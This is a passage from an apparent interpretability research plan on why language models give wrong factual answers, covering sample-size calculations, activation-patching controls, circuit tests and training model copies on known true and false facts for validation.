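The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real one-layer gap. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 usable pairs in 500 questions for each of their eight main models, so getting 126 pairs would take roughly 1,400 to 3,500 questions. Their wordings differed mainly in format, and the stricter rules here would exclude some pairs, so the test may need more questions than that.

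The standard deviation of 4 layers is a guess. If it were 6, the group would need 283 pairs, and detecting a difference of half a layer with a standard deviation of 4 would take 503. A pilot with about 30 pairs could give a better estimate. The group should look only at the spread of the pilot differences and not at their average, so that the pilot can't influence the main comparison.

Correcting for wording adds some uncertainty, but pairs with two right answers should be plentiful. With 1,000 of them and the same standard deviation, the required sample size rises only from 126 to 144.

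Separating recalled errors from guesses requires more questions. If 16% of the wrong answers were recalled, as the figures from Cheang and colleagues suggest for LLaMA-3-8B, the group would need about 790 pairs to obtain 126 with recalled errors. At the same yield, that would take between 8,800 and 22,000 questions, which is still feasible with an 8-billion-parameter model because each question needs only short answers. The group could also search for subjects with strong misleading associations, such as Obama and Chicago, but the results would then not represent errors in general.

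Failing to find a gap is informative only if the estimate is precise. With 126 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 layers on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a gap of a full layer, but an estimate of 0.5 would be consistent with either no gap or a gap of one layer.

Researchers who write down their criteria in advance also have to follow them afterwards. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) report a preregistered replication that met both of its effect-size criteria, but numerical noise left a comparison with control heads unresolved. Their rule required every criterion to pass, so they still describe the result as exploratory.

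### Patching between paired runs

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the logit lens is correlational rather than causal. The next step is therefore to take a run that gives the correct answer and copy its state at the last position into a run that gives an incorrect answer about the same fact, one layer at a time, to see at which layers the answer changes. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether a state from the incorrect run is enough to make a correct answer incorrect.

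Repairs at earlier layers are more informative than repairs at late layers, where the copied state may already contain the answer. By Agarwal's figures for Llama-3-8B, a patch at layer 15 copies the relation but not yet the subject, so if it repairs the answer, the failing run probably had a poor representation of what the question asked for. If only patches after layer 20 work, the problem more likely lies in extracting the attribute from the subject's state or in a later step. These boundaries are approximate, and the group should measure them again for its own models and prompts.

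Each patch needs several controls:

| State copied into the wrong run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The wrong run's own state | The code, since nothing should change |
| A right run on the same fact | Whether the state can repair the answer |
| A right run on another fact with the same relation | Whether the repair needs this particular fact |
| Another wrong run on the same fact | Whether any change of wording would help |
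| The original state plus a random vector | Whether any disturbance of that size would help |

*RouteVerify* (2026) uses both the self-patch and the random vector, which it scales to the same length as the real change. It also notes that beating the random vector isn't enough, because a patch may carry organised information unrelated to correctness. The third row addresses this problem better and is stricter than Ruscio and Thompson's unmatched questions. If a state from the same relation helps as much as one from the same fact at layer 15, that would be good evidence that the failing run lacked information about the relation.

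These wordings allow another check that takes no extra work. The state at the subject's name is the same in both runs, so copying it from one run to the other must leave the answer unchanged.

Patched states can also be unlike anything the model normally produces. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched state lies from the centre of the normal ones, taking their spread into account:

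D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here a is the patched state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of states from ordinary runs. The library flags values above 2 by default. That cut-off would be too low for a whole residual-stream state with 4,096 dimensions, because ordinary states would typically have a distance of about 64 if they followed a Gaussian distribution. The group should instead flag patched states whose distance exceeds that of, say, 99% of the ordinary states it left out when estimating μ and Σ.

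Some hypotheses also involve two parts of the network at once. Suppose attention in the middle layers supports "Washington" too weakly and late MLPs then favour "New". Patching each part separately doesn't show what would happen if both changed. Kadu and colleagues propose measuring all four combinations:

T = Y(both) − Y(attention only) − Y(MLPs only) + Y(neither)

Y could be the selection margin, and any part that isn't patched must stay fixed at its original output. For example, the margin might be −3 with neither patch, −1 with attention alone, −2 with the MLPs alone and +2 with both, so only patching both repairs the answer. Added together, the separate effects of 2 and 1 predict a margin of 0, but the margin with both patches is 2, so T is 2.

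If T is close to zero, the group can add the two effects. That was roughly true for the heads that Kadu and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small, where the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. In a typical run, T averaged 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. T may be different for factual recall in a larger model.

### Blocking the subject and testing the components

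The second intervention stops the last position from attending to the subject, as Geva and colleagues did, and measures how far the log-odds of the gold and emitted tokens fall. Log-odds can fall further for confident answers, so each wrong answer should be compared with a right answer that has a similar lead. Blocking attention to the same number of other words would show how much of the fall comes from blocking any words at all. The behavioural recall score and the effect of blocking should broadly agree, and the label "recalled" is doubtful where they don't.

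In the third test, the group finds the components that matter when the model recalls a right answer and checks whether they also produce its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting separately how often the reduced model gives the same wrong answer as the full model, a different wrong answer, or the right answer. All three outcomes are possible here because the answer options are the gold token, the emitted token and the decoys. If the full model wrongly answers "New York" and the reduced model answers "Boston", the reduced model has not reproduced the error.

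The result will depend on what replaces the missing components. In the name-completion task, the hand-built circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors when the replacements were averages over many prompts. When they came from a different prompt, it reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on right answers fell from 99.5% to about 91%. The group should choose one method in advance, report the other as a check, and repeat both for circuits of several sizes.

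As with blocking, the fair baseline is a set of right answers that have similar leads and were not used to find the components. The group can also estimate how much of any mismatch comes from the answers' different tokens by building the circuit from right answers that begin with some tokens and testing it on right answers that begin with others. It could then reverse the test by finding components on recalled errors and checking whether they reproduce right answers.

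*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares its chosen heads with an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. This control is a useful minimum, but searching for the best heads can also produce false positives. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 51 false positives if none had any effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary estimates can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go. The simplest remedy is to choose layers and heads using half of the facts and test them on the other half. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) repeats such a split 200 times, which also shows whether the choice depends on which facts were used to make it.

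Individual effects may also vary a lot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's causal effect in GPT-2 small varied widely between prompts for the same task, and that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits. They recommend repeating the whole search on resampled data, which they did 100 times, and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. This experiment should resample facts instead of prompts, because each fact appears in several prompts. If two circuits built from right answers overlap by only 30%, a 30% overlap between circuits for right and wrong answers isn't evidence that the mechanisms differ.

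### A model with known falsehoods

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which answers are recalled and which are guesses. A model trained on chosen facts would provide a reference case.

Sutradhar and Roger built a bank of about 10,000 false facts in 31 domains, each with a matching true version. Some contradict facts the model recalls reliably, while others are merely plausible. Another group concerns events after the model's training data ended, so the model has no earlier information about them.

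The group could use these facts to train two copies of the same model. The first copy would learn the true version of half the facts and the false version of the rest, and the second would learn the opposite. The true and false versions of each fact would have the same number and style of training documents. Slocum and colleagues also implanted true facts alongside false ones, so that a probe could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic training text. Each copy would need its own tuned lens, because the training changes its internal states.

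For events after the original training data ended, the model has no direct evidence about which version is true, so right and wrong answers should have about the same crossing layers and respond the same way to blocking, unless the false versions are less plausible or use different kinds of tokens. If a clear gap appears here, the group should check the analysis for flaws before interpreting any gap in ordinary errors. A gap would be more interesting for facts the model already knew, because the original answer may still compete with the new one.

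Questions about invented people can produce answers that are known to be guesses. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains models on synthetic biographies, so a model can predict certain details only if it learned them from those biographies. If researchers train a model on the biographies of 1,000 invented people and then ask it about those people and 500 others, every answer about the 500 others is a guess. The recall score should classify nearly all of these answers as guesses and most correct answers about the first 1,000 people as recalled. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) similarly provides documents about fictional events, with questions to go with them.

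The group could also create the other kinds of error. If 60% of the documents about a person give one birthplace and 40% give another, the two answers should compete. Dang and colleagues showed that training a model to answer questions about unfamiliar people can disrupt its access to facts it had already learned, which is an example of a failed stage. The group would then have trajectories for a wrong association, a guess, a competition and a failed stage, each with a known origin, and could check whether it can distinguish them using its measurements.

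These copies can validate the method but can't show where ordinary errors come from. Brief extra training may store facts differently from the original training, in which the facts appeared in far more varied text.

### What the results would mean

The results may well differ between kinds of error, so the group should read the table separately for recalled and guessed answers. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the model's answer, and "matched" means similar in token frequency, lead and answer length.

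| Result | What it supports | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled right and wrong answers match in crossing layer and in dependence on the subject. The same components produce both. The gold token never beats the decoys. | Wrong association | A separate mechanism for these errors |
| The gold token beats the decoys in the right run but not in the wrong one. States from the right run repair the answer at middle layers. | Failed stage | A missing fact |
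| Wrong answers depend little on the subject and rise much as they do for invented names. Right guesses behave the same way. | Guess | An internal sign of falsehood as such |
| The gold token beats the decoys and depends on the subject, but the wrong token overtakes it in later layers. | Lost competition | A pure guess or a missing fact |
| Matched right and wrong answers still differ among both recalled answers and guesses, under both lenses. Components found on right answers reproduce other right answers but not the errors. | A separate mechanism for errors | The view that only the stored content differs |
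| The gap in crossing layers disappears after matching, and the group has no causal results. | Nothing yet, since two mechanisms can have the same timing | Early crossing as evidence of a separate mechanism |
| The two lenses show gaps in opposite directions. | Nothing, since the gap may come from the lens | Nothing |
| The confidence interval includes both no gap and a gap of one layer. | Nothing without more pairs | Nothing |
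| Only late patches repair the answer. | Nothing about where the error began, since the patch may copy the answer itself | Nothing |
| The trained copies show a gap for events they had no way of checking. | Nothing until the group finds the cause | Any similar gap in ordinary errors |
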